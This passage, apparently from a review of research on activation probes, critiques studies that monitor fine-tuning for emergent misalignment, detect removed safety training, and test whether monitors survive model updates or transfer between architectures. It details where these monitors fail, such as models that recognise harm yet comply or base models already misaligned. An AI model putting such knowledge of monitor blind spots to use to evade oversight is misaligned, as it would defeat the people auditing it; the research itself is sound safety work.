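As a harmless comparison, Syed trained one more adapter for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with the same settings but on secure code. The direction for this adapter had a separability of 50.0% and an effect size of 0.0, compared with 99.6% and 95.5 for the insecure-code adapter. Syed concludes that the geometry comes from the training content rather than the fine-tuning procedure.

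The result is surprisingly clean. If researchers compute a mean-difference direction and score it on the same activations, the gap between the two groups can't be negative, and it is zero only if the two averages coincide:

v·μB − v·μA = v·(μB − μA) = v·v = |v|²

The effect size is then |v|/s, where |v| is the length of v and s is the spread within the groups along that line. Even a shift that has nothing to do with security gives a positive value. The effect size rounds to 0.0 only if it is below 0.05. For the insecure-code adapter it was 95.5, more than 1,900 times that threshold.

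Random changes would usually produce an effect size above 0.05. The random adapter described earlier makes changes a tenth as large as the spread between prompts. With 1,536 entries and 115 prompts, it would give a |v| of about √(1,536 × 0.1²/115) ≈ 0.37 spreads. Under the same assumptions, the effect size would round to 0.0 only if the changes were below about 1.4% of the spread. Real activations have fewer effective dimensions, so larger changes could also round to 0.0, but the secure-code adapter must still have had almost no effect on the average activation.

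The separability of 50.0% is also what we would expect if the adapter moved no prompt across the threshold. Each prompt's two activations would then be on the same side, so one would be classified correctly and the other incorrectly, giving exactly 115 correct out of 230.

One possible but unlikely explanation is that secure-code training really did leave the final-layer activation at the last prompt token unchanged. This activation determines the scores for the first token of the reply, so the model would have to open its replies just as the base model does. Fifteen of the 115 prompts are about coding, and training on thousands of code answers would probably change how the model opens at least some of its replies to them.

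Another possibility is that the adapter wasn't active when Syed recorded the activations. LoRA normally starts with one of its two matrices set to zero, so an adapter without its trained weights behaves exactly like the base model. All the scores along v would then be zero, and the effect size would be zero divided by zero, which a program may well report as 0.0.

Syed may also have used a different scoring rule from the one the description suggests, such as measuring the secure-code activations along the insecure-code direction. That would be a better test of a probe, but it wouldn't easily give 0.0 either. Two unrelated directions in 1,536 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.026, so a secure-code shift as long as the insecure-code one would typically have an effect size of about ±2.5 (95.5 × 0.026).

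The simplest explanation for both numbers is that the adapter was inactive, but the paper doesn't show whether it was. A count of responses containing unrequested code would help, but Syed reports no such count for this adapter. If the secure-code model also answered ordinary questions with code, an effect size of zero would be hard to believe. If it didn't, the control would be more credible, but we still wouldn't know whether the probe can ignore a harmless fine-tune that noticeably changes the model.

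The probe's 99.6% accuracy comes from comparing the insecure-code model with its base model. Syed also describes this figure as the accuracy for distinguishing insecure from secure fine-tuning, but reports no accuracy for sorting insecure-code activations from secure-code ones. The control covers one adapter in one of the four models.

Secure-code training data may not closely match the insecure-code data. Domingues and colleagues note that the usual secure-code dataset shares fewer than 5% of its prompts with the insecure one. If Syed used that secure-code dataset, any difference between the two adapters could partly reflect the difference in prompts.

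### Seven directions instead of one

In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They computed seven mean-difference directions in each model before any fine-tuning, one each for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting human correction), sycophancy and confidence.

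For each trait, they wrote five system prompts that told the model to show it and five that told it to do the opposite. They paired each prompt with 30 questions and took the difference between the two sets' average activations at the last input token. For each model, they used the layer where steering worked best, which was roughly halfway through.

They then fine-tuned the models. Every ten training steps, they averaged the model's activations over 115 neutral prompts, projected the average onto the seven directions, and subtracted the base model's values. This gave seven numbers, which measured how far the model's activations had shifted along each direction.

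The final step turned those numbers into a predicted rate of misaligned answers. Nghiem and colleagues fitted it separately for each model, on runs with insecure code, bad medical advice, a partly harmful mixture and ordinary maths problems. The monitor flagged a checkpoint if the predicted rate was above 6%. The researchers counted a checkpoint as dangerous if, after the usual exclusions, more than 6% of its answers to 72 questions were misaligned.

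The test used three datasets excluded from the fitting: risky financial advice, subtle misinformation, and number sequences with negative associations. Fine-tuning runs on these datasets produced 468 checkpoints, 217 dangerous and 251 safe.

| What the monitor used | How it made the prediction | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | Random forest | 4 (1.8%) | 5 (2.0%) |
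| Seven trait directions | Linear fit | 36 (16.6%) | 53 (21.1%) |
| One "evil" direction | Linear fit | 8 (3.7%) | 64 (25.5%) |
| One "evil" direction | Random forest | 32 (14.7%) | 21 (8.4%) |
| Size of the whole activation shift | Random forest | 52 (24.0%) | 5 (2.0%) |
| Training loss | Random forest | 102 (47.0%) | 40 (15.9%) |

The "evil" direction follows Chen and colleagues' 2025 work on persona vectors, which used single directions to monitor and limit changes in a model's character during fine-tuning. To build it, Nghiem and colleagues had each model write 1,000 pairs of evil and helpful responses, kept the suitable ones, and took the difference between the average activations for the two kinds. The direction caught nearly all the dangerous checkpoints, but with a linear fit it also flagged a quarter of the safe ones.

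The best monitor used seven directions. It and the monitor based only on the size of the shift both flagged 2.0% of safe checkpoints, so their miss rates can be compared directly. The seven directions missed 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints, while size alone missed 24.0%. The direction in which the activations moved therefore carried a lot of information beyond how far they moved. The choice of directions also mattered, since seven directions for traits such as humour and formality missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints and seven random directions missed 43.9%.

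The best result comes from a random forest, which is a nonlinear classifier, although each of the seven measurements it combines is linear. The forest averages many decision trees, each of which sorts cases by a series of cutoffs. It can learn, for example, that a drop in the harmlessness score matters only when the honesty score has also dropped. With a linear fit, the seven directions ranked checkpoints no better than the single "evil" direction (AUROC 0.936 versus 0.939).

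The best results, from the random forest, may also be slightly optimistic, because an auditor relying on the fitting data might have chosen a different method. Gradient boosting, a related method, ranked checkpoints in that data somewhat better, with an AUROC of 0.916 against the random forest's 0.889. On the test data, gradient boosting missed only 2.3% of dangerous checkpoints but flagged 11.6% of safe ones, almost six times as many false alarms as the random forest.

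Seven directions may not be necessary. When Nghiem and colleagues dropped traits one at a time, using only the fitting data to choose which to drop, honesty was the last one left. A random forest using only the honesty direction missed 2.8% of the dangerous checkpoints. They don't give its false alarm rate, so it might have had the same weakness as the "evil" direction.

The safe checkpoints were also fairly easy cases. Of the 251, 156 came from the number-sequence runs, which never became dangerous. Training on those sequences barely moved the activations, so a monitor could classify them as safe just because little had changed. The other 95 came from early in runs that later became dangerous, and all five false alarms were among them. The test therefore included no harmless fine-tune that had changed a model substantially.

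### Same prompts, safe answers

Nghiem and colleagues tested that missing case in a separate experiment. They took a dataset of stories that encourage reckless behaviour in extreme sports and had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious story for each prompt. They then trained each of the four models three times on 1,000 reckless stories and three times on the matching safe ones, with the same settings.

Training on the reckless stories led to misaligned answers at rates of 7.4% to 26.4%, depending on the model, compared with 0% to 0.5% after training on the safe stories. Yet the safe stories also shifted the activations along the seven trait directions. Their shift was 72% as large as that from the reckless stories in Llama, 65% as large in Qwen, and about a third as large in Gemma and Mistral. This makes the effect size of 0.0 for secure code seem even stranger, although the two studies used different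 models, layers and data.

A monitor that measured only distance would have had difficulty telling the safe runs from the reckless ones, because the safe runs moved 72% as far in Llama and 65% as far in Qwen. The random forest, which Nghiem and colleagues applied without refitting, predicted a much lower rate of misalignment for the safe runs. Their predicted rate was 21% of the reckless runs' rate in Llama and 39% in Qwen.

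Across all checkpoints, the monitor missed 6 of the 96 dangerous ones (6.2%) and flagged 2 of the 216 safe ones (0.9%). At the end of training, it flagged 10 of the 12 reckless runs and none of the 12 safe ones. This is the best evidence so far that directions computed before fine-tuning can help distinguish harmful from harmless training.

The result was weaker for Qwen, where the monitor missed 4 of 8 dangerous checkpoints. The six checkpoints missed across all models had misalignment rates between 6.1% and 8.3%, just above the cutoff. With at most 72 answers per checkpoint, one answer can decide whether a checkpoint counts as dangerous, so noisy labels may explain some of these errors. GPT-4o also wrote the safe stories in a separate step, so the two sets of stories could differ in style as well as safety.

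The linear fit flagged all 45 safe checkpoints in Mistral and missed all 8 dangerous ones in Qwen. But within each model it ranked dangerous checkpoints above safe ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC between 0.993 and 1.000. In Qwen it ranked them better than the random forest, which had an AUROC of 0.886.

The seven directions therefore contained a linear signal that separated dangerous from safe checkpoints, but the threshold was in the wrong place. An auditor could correct the threshold with a few labelled fine-tunes of the same model on similar content. Without them, the auditor could not tell that the Mistral alarms on safe checkpoints were false. Thresholds become even less reliable when the auditor moves to another base model.

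### When harmless training goes on for longer

Harmless shifts can also accumulate. One combined axis, running roughly from helpful and harmless towards power-seeking, accounted for 78.6% of the variation in how the fitting runs moved along the seven directions. In Llama and Gemma, maths training and bad medical advice moved the activations the same way along this axis, differing only in how far.

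Even within one model, distance along the axis was not enough to distinguish harmful fine-tuning from harmless fine-tuning. Two Llama fine-tunes moved equally far along the combined axis, but the one trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time, while the one trained on subtle misinformation did so 29.2% of the time. Their profiles across the seven individual traits did differ.

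Nghiem and colleagues then trained models for 626 steps on Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions and answers. Misalignment stayed below 6% throughout, but an alarm based only on distance along the main axis flagged about 69% of the checkpoints. They reduced this rate to 0% in three models and 2.8% in Gemma by adding a long harmless run to the fitting data and including the number of training steps as an input. The new alarm still flagged every dangerous checkpoint in equally long runs on risky financial advice.

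Using all seven directions made the long-run alarm less reliable. A linear version that combined them with the number of training steps wrongly flagged 95% of the harmless Llama checkpoints. The extra directions had helped when training resembled the data used to fit the alarm, but they gave the alarm more ways to fail when training differed from that data.

A company that receives only a finished checkpoint may not know how many steps the contractor used. It could ask, but the alarm would then depend on information from the party it is auditing.

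The fitting data also needs enough examples of harm, because the monitor couldn't learn to detect harm from harmless training alone. Nghiem and colleagues left all three harmful-advice datasets out of the fitting data, then tested the monitor on models trained on them. It missed 7.6% of the dangerous checkpoints, so it could generalise from one kind of harm to another. When they also left out the reckless sports stories, it missed 68.0%, including every dangerous checkpoint in three of the four models. For each of those three, the fitting data now contained between zero and three dangerous checkpoints.

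### Harmful data and harmful models

All of these tests depend on what counts as a harmful fine-tune. Syed labels models by their training data, while Nghiem and colleagues label checkpoints by their answers. The two methods can disagree, because a model can give harmless answers after training on harmful data, or harmful answers after training on harmless data.

None of the four models trained on the trait study's number sequences crossed the 6% threshold, although the sequences were meant to cause misalignment. Nine Mistral checkpoints did cross it after training on maths problems that were meant to be harmless. A rate just above 6% could be noise, but labelling every maths checkpoint "safe" would ignore the possibility that some were misaligned.

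Domingues and colleagues provide a broader comparison, although they measured only behaviour, without fitting probes. They trained eight models on each of 13 datasets intended to cause misalignment, producing 104 adapters. The behaviour of one model, Qwen3.8-27B, hardly changed with any of the datasets. Its average rate of misaligned behaviour rose only from 13.5% to 13.7%, even though the adapters had learned from their data and were active during testing.

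A probe would flag those Qwen adapters if it detected harmful training data, but not if it tracked behaviour. The company deciding whether to release the model would mainly want a probe that tracks behaviour. A probe that detects harmful training data could still be useful, because a flag would give the company a reason to ask the contractor questions.

The controls in the same study show that harmless fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour. On four behaviours that judges scored against a reference answer, the harmful adapters made the models worse by an average of 26% of the maximum possible, while the matched controls averaged −2%, a very slight improvement. On deception alone, the harmful adapters scored 43% and the controls −11%, so training on safe answers seems to have made the models somewhat more honest. A good probe would have to distinguish such an improvement from a deterioration,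 which a measure of distance can't do.

These adapters would make a good test set for the mean-difference method. They cover many topics, the harmful and harmless versions mostly share their prompts, and researchers already know how each harmful adapter behaves. Passing on all of them would be much stronger evidence for a probe than passing on the single secure-code adapter.

### Recognising harm is different from avoiding it

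Auditors can also use probes for harmful requests, like those Sim and Park compared, to check the model itself. If safety training creates the gap between harmful and harmless requests, a small gap might be a sign that someone has removed that training.

*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) tests this idea with AMS, a scanner published by Google. The test covers 14 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, including ordinary chat models, models without safety training, and versions modified to stop them refusing. The researchers held out each model in turn and set the threshold on the other 13. AMS classified 10 of the 14 held-out models correctly (71%). With so few models, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 42% to 92%.

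Models with a larger gap tended to comply with fewer harmful requests (correlation −0.55). But the rank correlation was weaker (−0.42) and no longer statistically significant.

AMS worked best on models with no safety training, where harmful and harmless requests were only 0.5 to 1.4 spreads apart. Results were mixed for models altered by abliteration, an edit that removes the direction a model uses to refuse. In an abliterated Llama model, the separation fell to 3.3 spreads, low enough for AMS to detect. In an abliterated Gemma model, it was still 4.5 spreads, and AMS needed a second check, which compares the direction itself with the original model's.

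Both checks failed to flag DarkIdol, a fine-tuned model that its makers advertise as uncensored. Its activations on harmful and harmless requests were 5.5 spreads apart, in the same direction as before fine-tuning, but it complied with 97% of harmful requests. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* classes this kind of change as undetectable by any method that only probes activations.

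AMS examined only a few directions, so that conclusion is too broad. But the failure makes sense for this kind of probe, because a model can represent very clearly that a request is harmful and still comply. A harmful-request probe measures whether the model recognises harm, while fine-tuning may change only how the model then responds. The probe could give almost the same readings before and after someone removed the model's refusals.

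Nghiem and colleagues derived their trait directions by varying instructions about how to behave, such as being honest or having no safety constraints, while keeping the requests the same. The resulting directions may reflect a model's disposition better than directions from a contrast between harmful and harmless requests. Nobody has tested whether they would have caught DarkIdol, though sending it a single harmful request probably would have.

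## Does a direction found in one model work in another, or after an update?

An auditor usually has to use a direction found in another model. The contractor's checkpoint is new, and nobody has sorted its answers into harmful and harmless, so the direction has to come from another fine-tune of the same base model, the base model before the update, or a different model altogether. Directions transfer best between closely related models, but the evidence conflicts even for those.

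### Between fine-tunes of one base model

Two fine-tunes of the same base model start from identical weights, so an auditor can apply a direction from one to the other without converting it. Weckauff and colleagues tried this with their six versions of Qwen, trained on insecure code and on harmful medical, financial, legal, security and sports advice. They ran each version's probe for harmful answers on the other five versions' answers. The probes beat chance for all 30 ordered pairs, and again worked best between layers 32 and 48.

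All six versions answered the same 350 questions, which may inflate these results. If certain questions lead every version to give harmful answers, a probe can beat chance by detecting only which question was asked. Testing each probe on both a new model and new questions in the same test would rule this out.

Weckauff and colleagues also computed the mean difference between harmful and harmless answers in each version. The medical, financial and sports directions had cosine similarities of 0.65 to 0.81 with one another, and the legal and security directions had a similarity of 0.81. These similarities are high for a space with thousands of dimensions.

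Cosine similarity does not reliably predict whether a probe will transfer. Weckauff and colleagues also computed directions for whether a model described itself as misaligned. The directions from the financial and insecure-code versions had an average similarity of 0.13, yet probes for self-description transferred between versions even better than probes for harm. This can happen when the two groups a probe separates are very far apart. If they are 20 standard deviations apart along a model's own direction, they can still be 2.6 standard deviations apart along a direction with a similarity of 0.13, which is enough to sort about 90% correctly.

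Nadaf compared how far and in which direction three harmful-advice fine-tunes of one 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had shifted from the base model. The three scored 0.90 on an index of how closely the shifts align (range 0.84 to 0.94 over 24 layers), while random adapters scored 0.11. Training on bad financial advice also made prepared harmful answers to medical questions more likely relative to harmless ones, and training on bad medical advice did the same for financial questions, though less strongly.

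Random adapters are a weak baseline. All three fine-tunes had learned to give advice, and three harmless advice fine-tunes might also align closely. Nghiem and colleagues found a similar overlap in Llama and Gemma, where ordinary maths training and bad medical advice moved the activations in the same direction along the main axis. An index of 0.90 therefore shows that these fine-tunes have a lot in common, but some of what they share may be unrelated to harm.

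Earlier work by Soligo and colleagues, which Nadaf summarises, went further by testing behaviour. Their directions from different Qwen fine-tunes mostly had similarities above 0.8. Removing one fine-tune's direction from others eliminated 90% of the misalignment in one test and 78% in another, which shared format alone is unlikely to explain.

Li and colleagues got the opposite result with a different pair of training sets. They computed a direction in a version of Olmo-3.1-32B trained on insecure code and removed it from a version trained on bad medical advice. Misaligned answers became significantly more common, although removing the medical version's own direction had made them less common. So a direction can fail to transfer between two models fine-tuned from the same base. The strongest evidence for convergence comes from models fine-tuned on harmful advice, and a direction computed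 from insecure-code training may not work in those models.

The same attention heads stood out in all three of Haseeb and Tahir's fine-tuned models, but this similarity can mislead, because a head could write something different in each model. Haseeb and Tahir therefore treat shared location and shared function as separate questions.

### Narrow faults with directions of their own

The strongest challenge to a general misalignment direction comes from models trained on acceptable data. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on answers that were appropriate in context. Some answers advised researchers to keep their data for reproducibility, and others involved selecting farm animals by sex. The models then applied the same practices where they were inappropriate, such as by advising an app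 to keep sensitive user data.

After the models were trained on animal breeding, 29% to 51% of their answers to questions about gender equality were misaligned, up from at most 3.4%. On Betley and colleagues' eight questions, the rate was at most 2% after training on any of the three training sets.

For each of three domains (gender equality, privacy and physical safety), Bakman and colleagues computed the mean difference between a fine-tuned model's misaligned and aligned answers. The three directions were nearly at right angles to one another. Adding each one to the base model produced misaligned answers more often than adding a random vector did.

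The choice of contrast doesn't explain why these directions diverge when others converge, because Bakman and colleagues followed Soligo's procedure, and Weckauff and colleagues also compared harmful with harmless answers and averaged over the answer's tokens. The choice of layer doesn't explain it, since both studies averaged their similarities across layers, and Weckauff's similarities were stable between layers. Noise is an unlikely cause. Even the lowest misalignment rate, 11.9% of 1,000 answers, left about 120 misaligned answers to average, and Braun's directions were fairly stable with 100 pairs.

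That leaves the data and the behaviour as possible explanations. The fine-tunes that converged were trained on harmful answers and became harmful on many topics, while each of Bakman's models learned one habit and misapplied it in one setting. There is no obvious reason why a direction for choosing by sex should resemble one for keeping data. Bakman's three domains also had separate test questions, whereas Weckauff's models all answered the same ones, which probably widened the gap.

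Both findings can therefore be right. Fine-tuning that changes a model's general character may move it in a shared direction, while a narrow fault has its own direction. A probe built from the usual harmful-advice models could easily miss a narrow fault.

Bakman and colleagues also averaged the change that fine-tuning made to activations at the last token of harmless training questions, then added that shift to the base model while it read the test questions. This produced misaligned answers much more often than adding a random shift did. An auditor therefore can't assume a shift is benign just because the prompts and training data behind it were.

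### The same model after an update

Companies also keep using monitors fitted to a model after the model changes. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tests what happens to these monitors. Duan fitted logistic-regression probes to Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, reading the last token of each prompt, to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and unsafe requests that resemble safe ones (the "refusal" probe).

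Duan then froze the probes, updated the models and scored the same test prompts again. The updates were quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory; LoRA adapters for following general instructions, for safety or for removing personal information; and a QLoRA safety adapter. Duan ran the LoRA adapters both as separate weights and merged into the base model. With five versions of each probe at six layers, Duan completed 2,520 tests.

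| Update | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 1.9% of tests | 0% |
| LoRA, separate | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantisation, unlike fine-tuning, is designed to preserve a model's outputs, and it seems to leave the activations nearly unchanged too. The contrast between the two is large and appeared in both models, but the main grid contains only four trained adapters per model, so there is less independent evidence than the number of tests suggests. The QLoRA figure also comes from a safety adapter alone, while the LoRA figure averages over adapters trained for three purposes, so these results don't show that QLoRA is worse for probes in general.

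The type of probe mattered as much as the type of update. Large drops occurred in 57.1% of tests for personal information, 35.9% for harmful requests, 21.0% for high-stakes situations and 7.9% for the refusal probe. The personal-information probes were the weakest to begin with, with a median AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.99 for the refusal probes. Some of the adapters had also retrained the behaviour that the personal-information probes were detecting. The stability of the refusal probes doesn't mean that the models kept refusing, as the DarkIdol case showed.

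These figures may understate the problem for a monitor with a fixed threshold. Suppose fine-tuning adds the same vector δ to every activation. Every score w·h then changes by w·δ, so the scores keep their order and AUROC stays the same, but the old threshold is off by w·δ. The drops in AUROC that Duan measured must come from changes that differed between prompts, on top of any uniform shift.

### Repairing a stale probe

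A probe can fail after an update because the information is no longer in the activations or because it is now encoded along a different direction. Duan fitted new probes to the updated activations in 42 cases, and the new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. So most of the information was still in the activations, but along a different direction from the one the old probe used.

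Fitting a new probe takes labelled prompts. Duan's cheaper repair, label-free realignment, needs only the two versions of the model and some ordinary prompts:

1. Run the same unlabelled prompts through the base model and the updated model, and save both activations for each prompt.
2. Fit a map A that turns each updated activation into the matching base activation, as nearly as possible.
3. For a new prompt, take the updated model's activation h′ and compute Ah′.
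4. Run the original probe on the result.

Suppose activations have two entries and the probe's score is the first one. In the base model, a harmful prompt gives (5, 10) and a harmless one gives (1, −5), so the harmful prompt scores higher. An update then turns every activation (a, b) into (0.6a − 0.8b, 0.8a + 0.6b). The two prompts now give (−5, 10) and (4.6, −2.2), so the harmless prompt scores higher. The map that turns (c, d) into (0.6c + 0.8d, −0.8c + 0.6d) restores the original activations. Fitting this map requires activations from both models on the same prompts, but no labels for which prompts are harmful.

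Duan tried realignment in 216 cases, using prompts that were not in the probes' test sets. In 105 cases the probe needed no repair, and realignment fixed the other 111. A repair counted as a success if it recovered half the lost AUROC or brought it back above 0.70. This is a lenient standard, but most repairs did much better. The personal-information probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC, and they returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. When Duan shuffled the pairs so that each activation was matched with the wrong prompt, the map made the probes much worse.

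This repair suits probes that detect a property of the prompt, such as whether it contains a phone number, because fine-tuning doesn't change that property. It would break a probe meant to detect the fine-tuning itself. Syed's probe, for example, measures the mean difference in activations between the base model and its adapter. If an auditor fits the map by ordinary least squares with a constant term, the realigned and base activations have the same average on the fitting prompts, so that difference would be exactly zero.

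Updates also reduce the accuracy of probes on a model's responses more than that of probes on its prompts. In a small check of 12 cases, Duan found that AUROC fell by 0.082 for response probes and by 0.030 for prompt probes.

### A change of training method or starting point

A monitor that tracks training can also become less reliable when the training method changes. Nghiem and colleagues fitted their seven-trait monitor on LoRA runs, then applied it to full fine-tuning runs, which change all of a model's weights. It still ranked the checkpoints well, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.93, and gave few false alarms. But it missed about 22% of the dangerous checkpoints, compared with 1.8% in the main test on LoRA runs.

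The directions barely changed between LoRA and full fine-tuning. For harmful datasets, the shifts produced by the two methods on the same model and data had a cosine similarity of at least 0.91. But activations kept moving for about 60 steps under LoRA and levelled off within 10 steps under full fine-tuning, so a threshold fitted to one method didn't suit the other.

The monitor that Nghiem and colleagues had fitted on clean models failed much more badly when training started from a misaligned model. It never raised an alarm at any threshold from 5% to 30%, probably because it measures movement since the start of training, and a model that is already misaligned doesn't have to move far. Refitting didn't solve the problem. With the threshold for "dangerous" at 5% to 15%, the refitted monitor flagged every safe checkpoint. At 22%, it flagged only 10% of the safe checkpoints but missed 21% of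 the dangerous ones. A company that compares a checkpoint with its base model therefore needs good reason to believe that the base model wasn't already misaligned.

### Carrying a direction to another architecture

Different models don't share a coordinate system, so a direction found in one has to be mapped into the other's coordinates before anyone can use it there. Activations have 1,536 entries in Syed's Qwen model and 2,304 in Gemma. Even when two models have the same width, the seventh entry in one doesn't correspond to the seventh entry in the other.

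Syed translated directions with ridge regression. Let each row of X_s be the source model's activation for one prompt, and let the same row of X_t be the target model's activation for that prompt. Ridge regression chooses the matrix W that minimises

‖X_t − X_sW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term measures the map's error in predicting the target's activations. The second penalises large entries in W, and Syed set λ to 1. The translated direction is v_t = v_sW. Syed fitted the map on "aligned" activations, apparently those of the two base models on the 115 prompts.

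That is very little data for fitting a map from Qwen to Llama, which has 1,536 × 2,048 entries, or about 3.1 million. The penalty still gives a unique solution, W = X_sᵀ(X_sX_sᵀ + λI)⁻¹X_t, but this map uses only the part of v_s that is a linear combination of the source model's activations on those prompts. It discards the rest, even if fine-tuning had its main effect there. The mapped direction is therefore a weighted sum of the target model's ordinary activations.

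The table gives Syed's results for all twelve pairs. Accuracy is the share of the target model's activations that the translated direction sorted correctly. The next column shows how steering changed the number of replies, out of 115, that contained unrequested code. For the six pairs in which steering worked, Syed repeated the random and right-angled controls and added a direction from the wrong source. The last column lists the controls that reduced these replies by at least half as much as the translated direction did.

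| From → to | Accuracy (95% interval) | Change in spillover | Controls that did at least half as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen → Llama | 77% (67–83%) | −46 | All three |
| Gemma → Qwen | 77% (64–85%) | −43 | Random, wrong source |
| Qwen → Ministral | 72% (65–80%) | −25 | Random, right-angled |
| Gemma → Llama | 87% (75–93%) | −23 | All three |
| Gemma → Ministral | 90% (84–93%) | −20 | All three |
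| Ministral → Llama | 92% (74–93%) | −13 | All three |
| Ministral → Qwen | 85% (67–87%) | −1 | |
| Llama → Qwen | 75% (68–81%) | 0 | |
| Llama → Ministral | 80% (69–84%) | 0 | |
| Llama → Gemma | 93% (8–97%) | 0 | |
| Ministral → Gemma | 90% (20–97%) | 0 | |
| Qwen → Gemma | 23% (4–97%) | 0 | |

### What the accuracies are worth

For nine of the twelve pairs, the whole interval lies above 50%. The other three are the maps into Gemma, whose intervals range from near-total failure to near-perfect success.

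Gemma's enormous effect size may explain this. A random direction has a cosine similarity of about ±0.02 with Gemma's direction. If activations varied equally in all directions, an effect size of 614 along Gemma's direction would be about 13 along the random one, enough to separate the two groups almost perfectly. Chance would determine whether the fine-tuned group scored higher or lower, so accuracy would be close to 100% half the time and close to 0% the other half. Intervals such as 4% to 97% closely match this pattern. The 93% accuracy for Llama to Gemma is therefore no better evidence of a shared feature than the 23% for Qwen to Gemma.

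Some of the other figures are hard to reconcile. Syed reports an effect size of 222.9 and an accuracy of 87% for Gemma to Llama. Groups that far apart wouldn't overlap, so either the threshold was badly placed or this effect size isn't the usual measure.

Syed tested translated directions only on insecure-code models, with no harmless fine-tunes for comparison. A translated direction that responds to any fine-tuning could have produced the same accuracies. Syed's conclusion that auditors could use translated directions to screen models from other families is therefore premature.

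### Why the steering results point to disruption

Steering with a translated direction cut spillover by 13 to 46 replies in six model pairs, but a random push of the same length achieved at least half the reduction in every pair. The reduction alone therefore doesn't show that the models share a feature for writing unrequested code. If the translated direction worked because it carried that feature, the random push should have had a much smaller effect.

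When adding an arbitrary direction also suppresses the behaviour, the simplest explanation is that both the arbitrary and the translated directions move the activation out of its normal range. At the final layer, this can change how a reply opens, which may be enough to stop it from containing code. Syed describes the translated directions as generic disruptors and warns of unpredictable effects on the model's other abilities.

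The controls don't rule out that the models share something. Syed reports only whether each control passed, which tells us that a random push in Llama removed at least 23 replies, while the direction from Qwen removed 46. Up to half the effect could still be specific to the direction. The result for Ministral to Llama is weaker still, because the direction removed only 13 replies, and two unsteered runs of Llama differed by 11.

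The length of the steering vector may explain why controls failed here after passing within models. When Syed steered Llama with its own direction, random vectors of matching length changed the count by at most 2. When the direction came from Qwen, a random vector added to Llama at the same layer lowered the count by at least 23. The most likely difference is that the translated direction, and so its control, was much longer, but Syed doesn't report the lengths.

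### Donors and receivers

Directions from Gemma reduced spillover in all three other models, and directions from Qwen did so in two. Directions from every other model worked in Llama, but Llama's own had no effect anywhere. Syed therefore calls Gemma and Qwen "donors" and Llama a "receiver", and advises auditors to take reference directions from donors.

The failed controls weaken this interpretation. In five of the six successful pairs, a direction from the wrong source did at least half as well as the right one, so the source didn't matter much. The pattern could instead reflect how long each translated direction was and how easily each target model is disrupted. Activation sizes differ greatly between models (by a factor of about 80 among the four that Nghiem and colleagues studied), and a fixed penalty of λ = 1 shrinks a map from small activations far more than a map from large ones.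 Five of the six failures changed the count by exactly zero, as a very weak push would, which also fits this explanation.

With only four models and one insecure-code adapter for each, some models would look like donors in almost any set of results. Syed could test the idea by scaling all the translated directions to the same length relative to the target model's activations. If Gemma's directions still did better than random ones, that difference would need an explanation.

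### Sharing a scale instead of a direction

Nghiem and colleagues avoided having to translate directions between models by computing the seven trait directions separately in each model, from the same prompts. They divided the shifts by the size of the model's activations. Only the final step, which turns the seven numbers into a predicted rate of misaligned answers, had to carry over between models.

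They fitted that step on their four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, then applied it to two larger models, Qwen2.5-14B and Microsoft's Phi-4, without using labelled runs from either.

| Target | Method | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B | Random forest | 55 of 55 | 0% |
| Qwen-14B | Gradient boosting | 52 of 55 | 3.2% |
| Qwen-14B | Linear fit | 19 of 55 | 0% |
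| Phi-4 | Random forest | 0 of 49 | 7.4% |
| Phi-4 | Gradient boosting | 0 of 49 | 7.4% |
| Phi-4 | Linear fit | 0 of 49 | 14.7% |

The random forest was the best method on the original four models, but it missed every dangerous checkpoint on Qwen-14B. A forest predicts by averaging training examples, so its predictions can be badly wrong when a new model's shifts fall outside the range of those examples. A linear formula is cruder, but its output keeps rising as the shifts grow. An auditor who chooses a method by its score on known models may therefore choose the one that transfers worst to new ones.

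The monitor worked on Phi-4 but failed on the larger Qwen model, even though the fitting data included a smaller model from the same family as Qwen and nothing related to Phi-4. Two target models are too few to show when transfer will succeed, and an auditor would have needed labelled checkpoints to find out which of the two the monitor worked on.

Refitting the random forest with labelled runs from Qwen-14B itself cut its misses from 100% to 16.4%, still without false alarms. Much of the original failure came from the threshold. Even before refitting, the forest ranked dangerous checkpoints above safe ones fairly well (AUROC 0.832), and the linear fit ranked them very well (0.936). Lowering the forest's alarm threshold from 6% to 3.5% would have cut its misses to 38%, but Nghiem and colleagues could find that threshold only by using the checkpoints' true labels.

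### Crosscoders

Syed recommends non-linear maps for work across architectures. The main candidate is the crosscoder, a separate network that learns a common dictionary of features from two models' activations on the same text. Each feature has one direction in each model. The crosscoder represents each pair of activations with a few active features, and choosing which features are active is the non-linear step.

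Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, trained a crosscoder on the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Their version has some features that belong only to Llama, some only to Qwen, and the rest to both. They used it to translate directions for "evil", "hallucinating" and "sycophantic" behaviour, computed in Llama alone, from Llama to Qwen. To translate a direction, they found the shared features whose Llama directions had the highest cosine similarity with it, then averaged those features' Qwen directions, weighted by similarity.

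If v has a similarity of 0.4 with one shared feature and 0.2 with another, the translated direction gives the first feature's Qwen direction twice the weight of the second's. No single feature had a similarity above 0.38 with any of the three behaviours, so the translation had to combine several.

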